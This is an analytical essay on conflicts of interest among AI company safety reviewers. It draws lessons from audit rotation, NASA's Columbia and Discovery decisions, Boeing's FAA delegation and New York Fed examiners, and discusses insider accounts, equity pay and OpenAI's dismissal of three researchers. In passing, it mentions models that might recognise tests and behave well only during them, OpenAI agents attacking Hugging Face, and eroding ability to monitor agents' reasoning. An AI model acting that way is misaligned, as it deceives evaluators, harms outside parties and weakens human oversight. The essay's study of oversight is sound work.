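Private evaluators depend mostly on their own rules and their contracts with developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

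Choosing the length of a cooling-off period is difficult. Auditing ties it to a year of accounts that the departing partner did not help audit. The closest equivalent for AI would be a release that the departing assessor did not assess, but if a developer releases a major model every two months, she could satisfy that rule almost at once. A fixed minimum of a year would be safer. It should also apply to people who leave a developer to join an evaluator, who might otherwise assess a model they helped to train.

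Secondments also create conflicts of interest. Suppose a company lends a researcher to a government institute for a year while it keeps paying her and she keeps her shares. She can't impartially assess her employer's models, and if she assesses a rival's model instead, her company gains from any delay she recommends. Because so few companies build the most capable models, almost every verdict would affect her own interests. The institute could still have her design tests and teach its staff, as long as other people chose which tests to use and judged the results.

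When an evaluator lends staff to a developer, it takes on the risk that ACCA's code describes. An employee who has helped a safety team for six months may come to share the team's priorities, so she should not assess its work when she returns.

### What rotation would cost a small field

Rotation requires more qualified people than there are reviewer positions. If a company needs N reviewers at a time, and each serves T years and then takes C years off, it must have at least N × (T + C) ÷ T qualified people. Longer terms reduce this number. With six positions and two years off between terms, one-year terms require 18 people and three-year terms require 10.

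When an audit firm has only a few people with the necessary skill, an independent regulator may let a partner stay on an audit beyond seven years if the regulator also sets other conditions, such as regular outside reviews of her work. AI developers generally have no regulator with that role. If a company exempted its own reviewers, outsiders could not tell whether it faced a real shortage or just wanted to keep an agreeable reviewer.

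The speed of AI development also makes the right term limit harder to choose. A partner who leads an audit for seven years judges seven sets of annual accounts. If a company releases a new model every two months, a safety reviewer would judge seven releases in 14 months. If reviewers become lenient because they have to defend their earlier approvals, their terms should probably be much shorter than seven years. But if they become lenient through friendship with the people building the models, the time they spend together matters more than the number of releases.

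Knowledge of a particular test may be out of date within a year, so an experienced safety reviewer has less of an advantage over a newcomer than an experienced auditor would. This makes replacing her less disruptive. Her knowledge of how the company works remains valuable, including which logs are reliable, which engineers understand a failure and which past concerns turned out to be serious. She can write much of this down for her successor.

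A company too small for full rotation could rotate tasks instead. A reviewer who has judged hacking tests for two years might switch to biological risks while someone else takes over the hacking tests. This would interrupt any habit of excusing the same weakness. The code lists a change of role among its possible safeguards. But she would need time to learn the new subject, and she would still work with many of the same people.

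### Whether rotation changes belief

Rotation is most useful against the small concessions that moral seduction theory describes, because a new reviewer has no earlier approvals of her own to defend. The adjustments in China fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Rotation weakens personal ties less in an AI company than in an audit firm. A partner who rotates off an audit must avoid frequent contact with the client's senior managers for years. A safety reviewer who moves to another team in the same company will still meet the same people, own the same shares and perhaps report to the same executive, so her move would not count as cooling off by the auditors' standard.

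Her belief in the mission is even less likely to change. The Swedish auditors who had served a client longer identified with it more, so shorter terms may limit attachment that grows on the job. But many safety researchers believed in their company's mission before they joined, and the company will usually choose their successors from colleagues who believe in it too. Participants in the E-Settle experiments also favoured their side within a single session, too quickly for any rotation schedule to prevent.

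A company that wanted reviewers with more varied beliefs would have to recruit some of them from other fields. It could bring in people from aviation safety, drug regulation or computer security for a fixed term and pair each with an experienced insider. The newcomers might trust the methods of their previous industry too much.

The company could test whether rotation makes any difference before relying on it. It could take 20 past release decisions, remove the outcomes, and ask long-serving reviewers, recently rotated insiders and people from other industries to judge the same evidence separately. If rotation mainly frees people from their own past decisions, the recently rotated insiders should be stricter than the reviewers who made those decisions. If a belief shared within the company matters more, both groups of insiders should give similar answers, and the people from other industries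 should give different ones. The outsiders might also differ because they lack experience, so the company would need to include a few cases in which later events had shown who was right.

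## Case reports from spaceflight, aviation and bank supervision

An AI company may have few release decisions where later events showed who was right. Older industries have more such decisions, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of them in detail. At NASA, Boeing and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, people responsible for safety shared an employer, a mission or an office with those they checked, and their checks failed. In another case at NASA, committed insiders stopped a launch for good reasons.

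### NASA's safety staff and the foam strike

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's heat protection. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

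For decades, NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they checked. Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but those same programmes funded them. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission recommended a new office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programmes and space centres for money. Congress's auditors wrote in 1990 that the structure might have "appeared adequate", but that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation.

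By 2003, the amount of safety work a programme could buy from a space centre's safety staff depended partly on its budget. The shuttle programme therefore helped pay the people who were supposed to question it. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the programme on safety while also representing the centre and NASA headquarters. Before each launch, the official also ran a safety review for headquarters that covered the official's own work. An accountant would call the funding arrangement a self-interest threat and the launch review a self-review threat.

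Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier reasons for accepting foam loss and went ahead. Nobody discussed the incident at the review for Columbia's last flight. Moral seduction theory describes a similar process, in which each approval makes the next one easier.

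Launch video showed foam hitting Columbia. A team of engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused because they saw no danger to the flight. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. They relied on a model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Their briefing, already cut to 40 minutes, became a three-minute item at a meeting of the flight's managers.

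Safety staff worked alongside the engineers and managers, but the Board found them "largely silent". They were silent partly because they were formally dependent. Without their own money and analysts, they could either approve the engineers' work or argue against people who knew much more.

It does not explain why worried engineers had so little influence. Engineers at two NASA centres described their concerns in emails that never reached the managers in charge, and some ran simulated landings after hours. The Board blamed rank, distance and managers who announced their conclusion before hearing the evidence. The engineers were independent in fact, because they had judged the danger for themselves, but their judgment did not reach the people who made the decision.

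### The technical authority NASA was told to create

The Board recommended an independent authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements. It would decide which faults were abnormal, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and be the only body that could waive a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

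Control of waivers mattered because the programme had listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review.

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme provided one model. Its staff are insiders too, because one organisation designs, tests and maintains the reactors. But the programme separates authority over technical safety from responsibility for cost and schedule, and its leaders encourage minority opinions. If nobody disagrees, managers must look for weaknesses themselves. The programme's director serves at least eight years, compared with one-year terms for members of OpenAI's advisory group.

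The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of schedule and cost pressure. The rockets it checked failed on 2.9 per cent of launches, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. Independent checks may explain much of this gap, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected people inside NASA to resist its changes. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity, and a separate task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15. When Discovery returned to flight in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off its tank. This showed that NASA had not solved the foam problem, but not whether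 its reviewers had become more independent. A launch decision four years later gives better evidence on that question.

### The launch that insiders stopped

Part of a valve in the shuttle Endeavour's hydrogen system broke off during launch in November 2008. Endeavour returned safely, but engineers feared that a fragment could puncture a hydrogen line on another flight. Discovery was due to fly next with the same kind of valve. Only twelve valves certified for flight existed, and nobody had made new ones for years. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes how NASA decided whether to launch.

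At the first readiness review, on 3 February 2009, NASA's engineering and safety organisations said they needed much more evidence. Managers wanted to launch before mid-March to avoid interfering with a Russian flight to the space station. They held a second review on 20 February, although some engineers and safety staff doubted they were ready for it.

More than a hundred people attended the meeting, which lasted nearly 14 hours. Gene Grush, an engineer, learned by phone during the meeting that one set of tests had fired fragments that were too soft, and he told the room that the results were less reassuring than they had seemed. A chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined".

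Near the end, the chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, explained how a delay would affect the space station and later flights. Some people took this as pressure to approve the launch, while others considered it information they needed. Gerstenmaier gave the groups 40 minutes to confer, then asked each for its recommendation. The engineering and safety organisations said they were not ready to fly.

Reports from the time support this account. The day before the review, Harwood wrote in *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate* (2009) that some managers wanted to redesign the valves, while others thought testing had shown that Discovery could fly safely. Harwood's *Shuttle launch put on hold* (2009) confirmed that the managers failed to agree and set no launch date. Gerstenmaier defended the delay in public, and SpaceNews quoted him as saying schedule pressure had not driven the decision.

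Engineers then found a way to detect cracks without polishing the valves, since polishing would have made them unfit to fly. They also found evidence that small cracks grew too slowly to break a valve in one flight. A third review on 6 March approved the launch, and Discovery completed its mission safely.

Discovery might have flown safely in February too, so the successful flight doesn't prove that the delay prevented a disaster. The decision was good because people knew at the time that one important test was invalid and other results were incomplete. The people who refused to approve the launch worked in the same programme as those who wanted to go ahead, and they stopped it without having to bring in an outsider.

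The way NASA ran the review probably helped. Before Columbia's loss, managers expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but for Discovery they expected the engineers to show why it was safe to fly. Gerstenmaier also asked every group for an answer, so nobody could mistake silence for agreement.

Bill McArthur, who managed safety for the shuttle, credited a change in NASA's culture. Another participant said it felt much better than before because people had listened. Kohut and Cohen published this account in a NASA magazine, and NASA had an interest in showing that it had improved. Both its structure and its culture had changed since 2003, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. A delay also set NASA back by only a few weeks and didn't threaten a lead over a competitor.

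### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of American airliners, but it delegates much of the checking to the companies that build them. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people carry out inspections, approve designs or witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employs these "unit members" and sets their pay. They may be the closest parallel to safety staff at an AI company, although they apply the government's rules instead of their employer's.

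Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing and the FAA had judged the design safe, even though one bad sensor could cause this. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that required, among other things, an expert review of the FAA's delegation system.

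The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel began work in 2023, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents. It could describe the pressure on ODA unit members, but could not show that the pressure had led anyone to approve the MAX.

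By then, Boeing had reorganised its unit members to protect them from managers who wanted a favourable answer. The panel thought this had made retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay or furlough order. Some unit members reported that their leaders had started treating them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked.

Part of the reorganisation existed only "on paper". Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. A company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could still take part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. An outsider studying the new organisation chart would have thought these engineers were more independent than they were.

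Unit members' fear of retaliation comes directly from their formal dependence on Boeing, which controls their careers. Other problems had more to do with trust. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, would keep them anonymous, so they preferred to report safety concerns to their managers. The panel couldn't establish whether managers systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from within their own reporting chains.

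Boeing had made product safety part of the annual bonus formula for executives, but safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of the 2022 award.

The rules against interference made some engineers hesitate to discuss whether a design complied with the regulations, because others might mistake a heated argument with a unit member for undue pressure. The panel advised Boeing to make clear that unit members could mentor colleagues without losing their independence. An AI company that separates testers from builders could also lose useful conversations if people become afraid to disagree.

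Some of the pressure came from the FAA itself. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. A unit member could be independent in fact and in appearance and still have no effect on such a decision.

The panel also had ties to the organisations it examined. The law required it to include an FAA employee who had overseen aircraft manufacturers, and the manager of the FAA's certification office for Boeing held that seat. This created a self-review threat because the panel was judging the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing's conduct, though it still criticised both organisations.

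According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one. But agreement doesn't show that a unit member can now reject a design without harming her career. When the panel asked for measurements of whether Boeing's earlier changes had worked, the company provided none. Boeing could start by comparing the pay and promotions of unit members who often object with those of similar colleagues who rarely do. The reform has clearly improved independence in appearance, but its effect on independence in fact will remain uncertain until someone produces such evidence.

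### Why bank examiners deferred

Bank examiners depend much less on the companies they judge. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the American central bank, pays its own examiners. Some of them work inside the largest banks and, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, spend their days among the people they supervise.

After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley wanted to know why his institution had failed to see the danger. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to investigate on the condition that Beim keep the results secret.

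Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the New York Fed's greatest obstacle was its own culture, which had become too risk-averse and too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often made them merge their findings into a weaker consensus.

Suppose one examiner thinks a bank could not survive a fall in house prices, and another thinks the problem is minor. Their boss asks for a statement they can both accept, and they write that the bank should improve its planning. The first examiner is still just as worried, but the bank reads a mild suggestion and does little.

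The banks did not pay these examiners, so formal dependence on the banks explains little of this. Daily contact with bankers may have made examiners more sympathetic, but Beim described a fear of their own superiors. Moving examiners out of the banks would not have removed that intimidation threat. Similarly, an outside evaluator of AI models may still face pressure even though the developer doesn't employ her, because her own managers may want to keep a good relationship with the developer.

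The Federal Reserve's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Supervision* (2010) proposed more central control of supervision by senior officials, teams from several disciplines, and statistical models to supplement the examiners' work. These changes could keep a group of examiners from growing too close to the bank it supervised. But they could also give senior officials more opportunities to soften findings, which was part of the problem Beim had identified.

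Beim's report became public during a lawsuit between the New York Fed and Carmen Segarra, a former employee. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for following recommendations from Beim that it had not followed itself. She had secretly recorded meetings while working in the offices of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* argued that her recordings supported the view that the New York Fed's culture had not changed. The New York Fed strongly denied this.

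Recordings can show how examiners spoke to one another and to a bank, but not why an employer dismissed someone. Segarra's recordings also covered only meetings she attended, so they can't show how common deference was elsewhere. Disputes over dismissals at AI companies can be hard to settle for the same reasons.

Keeping the report secret may have encouraged employees to be more honest with Beim, which would have helped the New York Fed improve its judgment. It did not improve independence in appearance, because outsiders could not see what he had found or check how the organisation responded. When the report came out years later, it made the New York Fed look worse. The dispute over Segarra leaves it unclear whether the reforms had made examiners more independent in fact.

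### What dependence explains and what it doesn't

New York's examiners deferred to banks that did not pay them, while NASA's engineers stopped Discovery from launching even though their own employer wanted to launch it. Financial separation therefore does not guarantee independent judgment, and people can sometimes judge well without being financially separate.

Formal dependence still matters. Columbia's safety staff needed the shuttle programme's resources to do a proper analysis, and Boeing's unit members risked their careers if they objected. Separate funding and protection from retaliation address these problems. They help less when a reviewer has no doubts or when her managers ignore the ones she reports.

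Investigators can't always distinguish fear from sincere bias, because an official who stays silent may either fear her managers or agree with them. The examiners who feared contradicting their bosses had a personal reason to hold back, so they fit the economic account of bias better. Many of Columbia's managers seem to have believed the foam was harmless, which fits moral seduction theory. Protecting people who speak up would help the examiners more than it would have helped those managers.

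None of the inquiries measured how strongly people believed in their organization's mission. NASA's managers may have believed deeply in human spaceflight, but they also had a schedule to meet and years of apparently successful flights behind them. The Columbia case shows that committed people can make a terrible mistake together, but it doesn't establish how much their commitment contributed to the mistake.

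### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Inquiries usually begin after a disaster, so they rarely show how often the same behaviour came before a success. By 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8 per cent. Suppose safety staff had been silent before both losses and before 100 of the 111 safe flights. Disaster would then have followed silence 2 times in 102, or about 2 per cent of the time. That is close to the overall loss rate, so silence would have been almost useless as a warning. If they had been silent before only 20 safe flights, the figure would have been about 9 per cent. An inquiry into only the two disasters could not distinguish these possibilities.

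Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, and the Columbia Board acknowledged that it was describing NASA's blind spots in hindsight. Before the accident, foam had repeatedly struck shuttles without destroying one, which could reasonably have seemed reassuring at the time.

Some evidence avoids this problem because people wrote it down before they knew the outcome. Congress's auditors criticised NASA's safety organisation 13 years before Columbia's loss, and another review repeated the criticism in 1999. While Columbia was still in orbit, the head of its management team wrote in an email that the earlier argument for flying after foam loss was "lousy". An AI company could preserve the same kind of evidence by keeping dated, unaltered records of its reviewers' doubts, including doubts about releases that turn out well.

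These fields also had much better data on failure than AI does. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident when the Board examined them. If the risk was constant, that record gives 95 per cent confidence that it was below about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. No AI developer has a comparable record for catastrophic risk, and developers replace their models so often that data about old ones may not apply to new ones.

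A Boeing unit member who refuses to approve a design can also point to a federal regulation that it fails to meet, while a safety researcher who wants to delay an AI model often has to rely on a safety framework that her own company wrote and can revise.

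## What people inside AI companies report

Outsiders have no investigation of an AI company's release decisions as detailed as the Columbia board's investigation of NASA, so they depend mostly on what current and former employees choose to tell them. People who have worked under pressure can describe how it feels and name causes outsiders wouldn't think to look for, but they can't show how common those causes are. Ten employees who describe the same pressure could be ten of the twelve people on a safety team or ten of several thousand staff. Employees also can't report bias they don't notice in themselves, and E-Settle's agents noticed little of theirs.

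### Gao's list of distortions

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that the thinking of safety researchers at AI companies is "extremely distorted", and that people should consider this before taking such a job. He gave several examples when readers asked for them.

Researchers have an incentive to pick projects that also make models more capable or can go into a product. They also find it easy to justify a tiny improvement to something very large, which draws them away from more ambitious work.

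Gao's other examples are more relevant to release decisions. Once a safety method seems to work, people have little incentive to ask how it might eventually fail. They also trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. A reviewer who has watched a model refuse 2,000 dangerous requests may therefore give little weight to the argument that a later model could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Employees also come to think it is good for their company to go faster and win. Gao thought Anthropic was especially bad about this, but he works for its main competitor and sees it from outside.

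He added that employees overrate their inside knowledge and underrate outside work. In the discussion that followed, someone quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on how officials who gain access to secret information soon regard everyone without it as a fool, and need two or three years to learn how often it misleads them. Another commenter pointed out that most staff at AI companies have not been there that long. A safety reviewer in her first year may be in the worst position to judge an outsider's criticism, because she has just learned how much the outsider doesn't know.

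Gao suggested checking all this against what employees fail to predict. He thinks the typical employee often underestimates how much models will improve and how many alarming failures of safety training will occur, and he doubts this is a coincidence. One person replied that many people outside the companies have also underestimated progress.

His check would work better if people wrote their forecasts down. If a company's safety staff give each of 20 possible failures a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year, they should expect about two. If six happen, and the failures are independent, the staff were either very unlucky or too optimistic, because accurate forecasters would see six or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Finding out whether working at the company had made them optimistic would require asking similar experts elsewhere the same questions. The staff forecasts mentioned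 in xAI's safety framework could supply the company's side of that comparison.

Gao conceded that LessWrong, the forum where many of the companies' critics write, also has distortions, which push roughly the other way. He considers it closer to the truth, but he advises people to spend time in both places and correct for the distortions of each. Another participant objected that the truth need not lie between two groups, and that people who choose which views count as extreme can easily see themselves as the sensible centre. This participant agreed with Gao's main claim but admitted that outsiders find it hard to test, so each side keeps believing what it already believed.

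### Carlsmith's precautions

Gao described the effects of working at an AI company, while Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, tried to anticipate them. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the donor since renamed Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a role closer to building safety measures than to testing or reviewing.

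He expected the company to be a very particular environment, perhaps an echo chamber, and thought people easily absorb the opinions around them. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with one another. But he would not promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to distrust conclusions he had not yet reached.

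The essay is a dated record that readers can compare with what he writes later. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building AI systems far more capable than people. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought Anthropic might reach a point where it should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. If he dropped that last worry after three years at the company, readers would notice the change. They could not tell whether he had learned something reassuring or had grown comfortable, unless people with similar views who stayed outside had changed their minds too.

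Carlsmith also recognised that joining Anthropic might signal more approval of the company than he felt, and he wrote partly to correct that impression. He decided to join even though he worried that Anthropic already employed so many safety researchers that the field could fall into groupthink and become reluctant to criticise the company.

His reasoning shows that a person can seriously doubt a company and still believe in its mission. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build such powerful systems was that someone else might build them if the company didn't. He accepted this version of "better us than them", but thought a wiser world would allow none of the companies to proceed.

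In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee wrote that social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more than shares do. The employee thought that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily affects a person's outlook ten times as much as shares. The employee also listed the influence of a stable, prestigious job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of knowing things that others don't. The employee could not remember ever thinking about shares when arguing inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money.

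A reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. E-Settle's agents give some support to both the reader and the employee. The agents underestimated their own bias, but the type of pay made little difference to that bias, at least with only a few dollars at stake. The employee accepted that readers had no particular reason to believe the claim.

### Shares that arrive over several years

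AI companies pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. Employees usually earn, or "vest", their equity over several years and lose any unvested portion if they leave. The self-interest threat is therefore larger than it would be if only the share price affected the value of their equity.

Suppose a reviewer is granted shares now worth $4 million that vest in equal parts over four years. After two years, she owns half of them, and the other $2 million has yet to vest. She is considering objecting to a release. She thinks her objection has a 20 per cent chance of causing a delay that would cut the share price by 5 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of eventually leading to the loss of her job.

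| What she could lose | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of all her shares, after a delay | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Shares that have not vested, after dismissal | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

Her expected loss is about $140,000, and most of it comes from the small chance of dismissal. Selling every share she owned would reduce the total only to about $120,000. She might not be able to sell them, because staff at a privately held company often have to wait for it to arrange a sale. A company could reduce the loss from dismissal by letting safety staff keep their unvested shares, but this would also reward anyone dismissed for actually breaking its rules.

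Carlsmith planned to arrange his spending so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, though he expected some risk to remain. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might one day have to conclude that a model was unsafe. He replied that refusing them would give him less reason to be biased (independence in fact) and let the world see that he had less reason (independence in appearance). He cared more about the first. He still planned to take the shares for the time being because he wanted to be able to give money away, and he also mentioned his own freedom, his family and the possibility of having children.

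Carlsmith then considered several changes to how AI companies pay people. They could pay everyone in cash, including executives, who tend to have the most shares and the most influence over a release. If the rule covered only reviewers, the final decision would stay with people who have more money at stake. Or companies could pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay level with their colleagues'. A company would have to spend cash it might prefer to use elsewhere, and staff would miss any later rise in the shares, but a reviewer's wealth would no longer depend on the model she is judging.

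If companies paid safety staff less, they could lose good people. Carlsmith thinks many strong AI researchers care somewhat about safety and quite a lot about money, and lower pay would push them towards making models more capable. He is also unsure about a norm of safety staff voluntarily giving up their shares, because shares make up a large part of total pay. The people most willing to accept such a cut would probably be the firmest believers in the mission, so a company could reduce the self-interest threat but end up with reviewers who are more biased by that belief.

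Giving the shares to charity doesn't solve the problem either. According to an Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half their equity, and later employees' one to one on up to a quarter. If the reviewer in the example were an early employee who pledged half her shares, charities could receive $8 million with the match. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a 5 per cent drop would cost the charities $400,000 and her personally $100,000. If she cares about those charities, the pledge gives her more reason to want a high price. The employee who doubted that shares mattered said that colleagues have promised so much to the same causes that giving up one person's shares would barely change that person's hopes for Anthropic's success.

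Owning company shares can make a reviewer's warning more persuasive to colleagues. If she tells them that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them, they have less reason to think she is careless with their money. The public may trust the same warning less, because many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. Outsiders would find a reviewer with no shares easier to believe.

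### What staff may say

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, even though the shares he could lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith thought this was bad, but noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

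These agreements make testimony from that period hard to interpret, because a former employee who praised a company or said nothing might have been protecting her savings.

Companies also influence what current staff publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the dangers of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A reviewer who expects the communications department to remove a worrying paragraph may stop writing such paragraphs.

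Carlsmith negotiated terms for his writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He said he would regard losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave, but he expected informal pressure to remain. He has the least freedom to write about his work at Anthropic, which is the subject he will know best. Most new employees also have less bargaining power than a well-known writer.

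### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three researchers who in September 2026 were speaking openly about the dangers of AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes their posts. Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, and Jasmine Wang warned against racing to build AI that improves itself. Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

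OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three researchers. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It acknowledged that some of the violations involved an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Korbak was on the safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to study the attack. Korbak was their main technical contact.

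On 8 October the three gave their own accounts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed that access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

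In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had instead dismissed him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He also pointed out that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once. METR would not comment.

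The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated harsh public criticism from these employees for weeks and had kept Gao and other critics in their jobs, so criticism alone probably doesn't explain the dismissals. But all three were outspoken, and two had helped investigate an incident that embarrassed the company. They say they were told little, and OpenAI has published nothing that lets outsiders check its version. Both explanations could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To test that, an independent reviewer would have to read the investigation and find out whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

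A dismissal can create an intimidation threat whether or not it was fair, because the accountants' code counts perceived pressure as well as actual pressure. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. CNBC (2026) reported his claim and OpenAI's objection to it. His account of their fear is second-hand, but even a fair dismissal could cause such fear if colleagues don't know what the person did wrong.

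METR might ask a tester at an AI company for a set of logs, one of which mentions a model the company has not announced. Before the dismissals, she might have sent the logs and told her manager about the problem. Now she may ask the legal department for written permission, and METR may not get the logs until after it has finished its report. The evaluators will then know less when they judge the model, even though she hasn't changed her mind about it and nobody has threatened her.

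In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to support open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi replies that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only actions that require some sacrifice could now convince its staff. But thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it could not ethically or legally disclose.

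Clear rules would be the easiest of these remedies to adopt. As part of his ordinary work, Korbak had to judge how much to tell METR. If OpenAI had published what a technical contact may share and who can approve an exception, his colleagues and the public could now compare his conduct with those rules.

### Why others resigned

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking a security concern to the board.

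Others left by choice. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on controlling very advanced AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power even though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. Leike believed he knew what safety work the company needed but could not get the means to do it, much like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia in orbit. Kokotajlo said he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. Neither Leike's complaint nor Kokotajlo's is mainly about biased judgment.

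More recent resignations have often been about the companies' culture. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Jacob Coxon, whose departure from Anthropic in September set off much of the public debate, objected to the AI race itself.

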